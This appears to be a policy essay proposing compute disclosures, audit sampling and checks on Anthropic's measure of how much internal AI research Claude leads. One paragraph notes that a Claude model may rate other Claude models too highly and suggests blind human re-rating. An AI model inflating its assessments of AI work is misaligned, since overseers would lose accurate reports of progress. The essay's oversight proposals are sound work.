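Regular figures on how laboratories divide their compute would improve tests of whether capability follows compute. Anthropic has published one snapshot, estimating that from 13 to 20 July 2026 AI-driven research used about 12 percent of its R&D compute and safety work about 6 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training, so the 6 percent doesn't measure its whole safety effort. One week of data from one company also can't show a trend. Anthropic proposed the measure partly because compute is one of the inputs to AI research that outsiders can most easily verify, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

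Larsen and Dean suggest a disclosure every two weeks, with an independent audit, an estimated error rate and the ratios used to convert different chips to a common unit. Companies would also describe a random sample, weighted by compute, of perhaps 30 projects they had classified as unrelated to capabilities. If 10 percent of that compute went to capabilities work, the sample would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one misclassified project. If only 2 percent did, the chance would be 45 percent, so repeated samples would be necessary.

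If laboratories also agreed to limit capabilities research, these disclosures would show a large change in R&D compute on a known date. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Comparing capability growth before and after the cap would test that estimate.

Anthropic's measure of AI-led research would help show whether research is speeding up. Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It led or collaborated on more than 90 percent. To build the measure, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. It used Claude to study how staff did the tasks and a separate Claude model to rate how far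 AI had automated them.

The 26 percent measures a share of the work, not speed. If Claude did that share instantly and everything else took as long as before, total output would rise by only 35 percent. The share can also jump when a small improvement moves many tasks from "AI collaborates" to "AI leads". A Claude model may rate other Claude models too highly, or rate the same work differently after an update. Anthropic could check for this by asking people to rate a random sample without seeing Claude's ratings, and by having each new version rate the same sample again.

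Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor such measures. These evaluators would learn more if laboratories also told them how much compute they used at each stage of training each important model, when staff first used the model and when it was released. The evaluators could then use the two dates to measure how far public indicators lag behind internal progress.

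The most valuable addition to the data on adoption and outcomes would be a survey that follows the same firms for several years and links their hours of AI use to official records of output, pay and hiring. Statistical agencies already hold most of those records, so they would mainly need to ask firms regularly about those hours.
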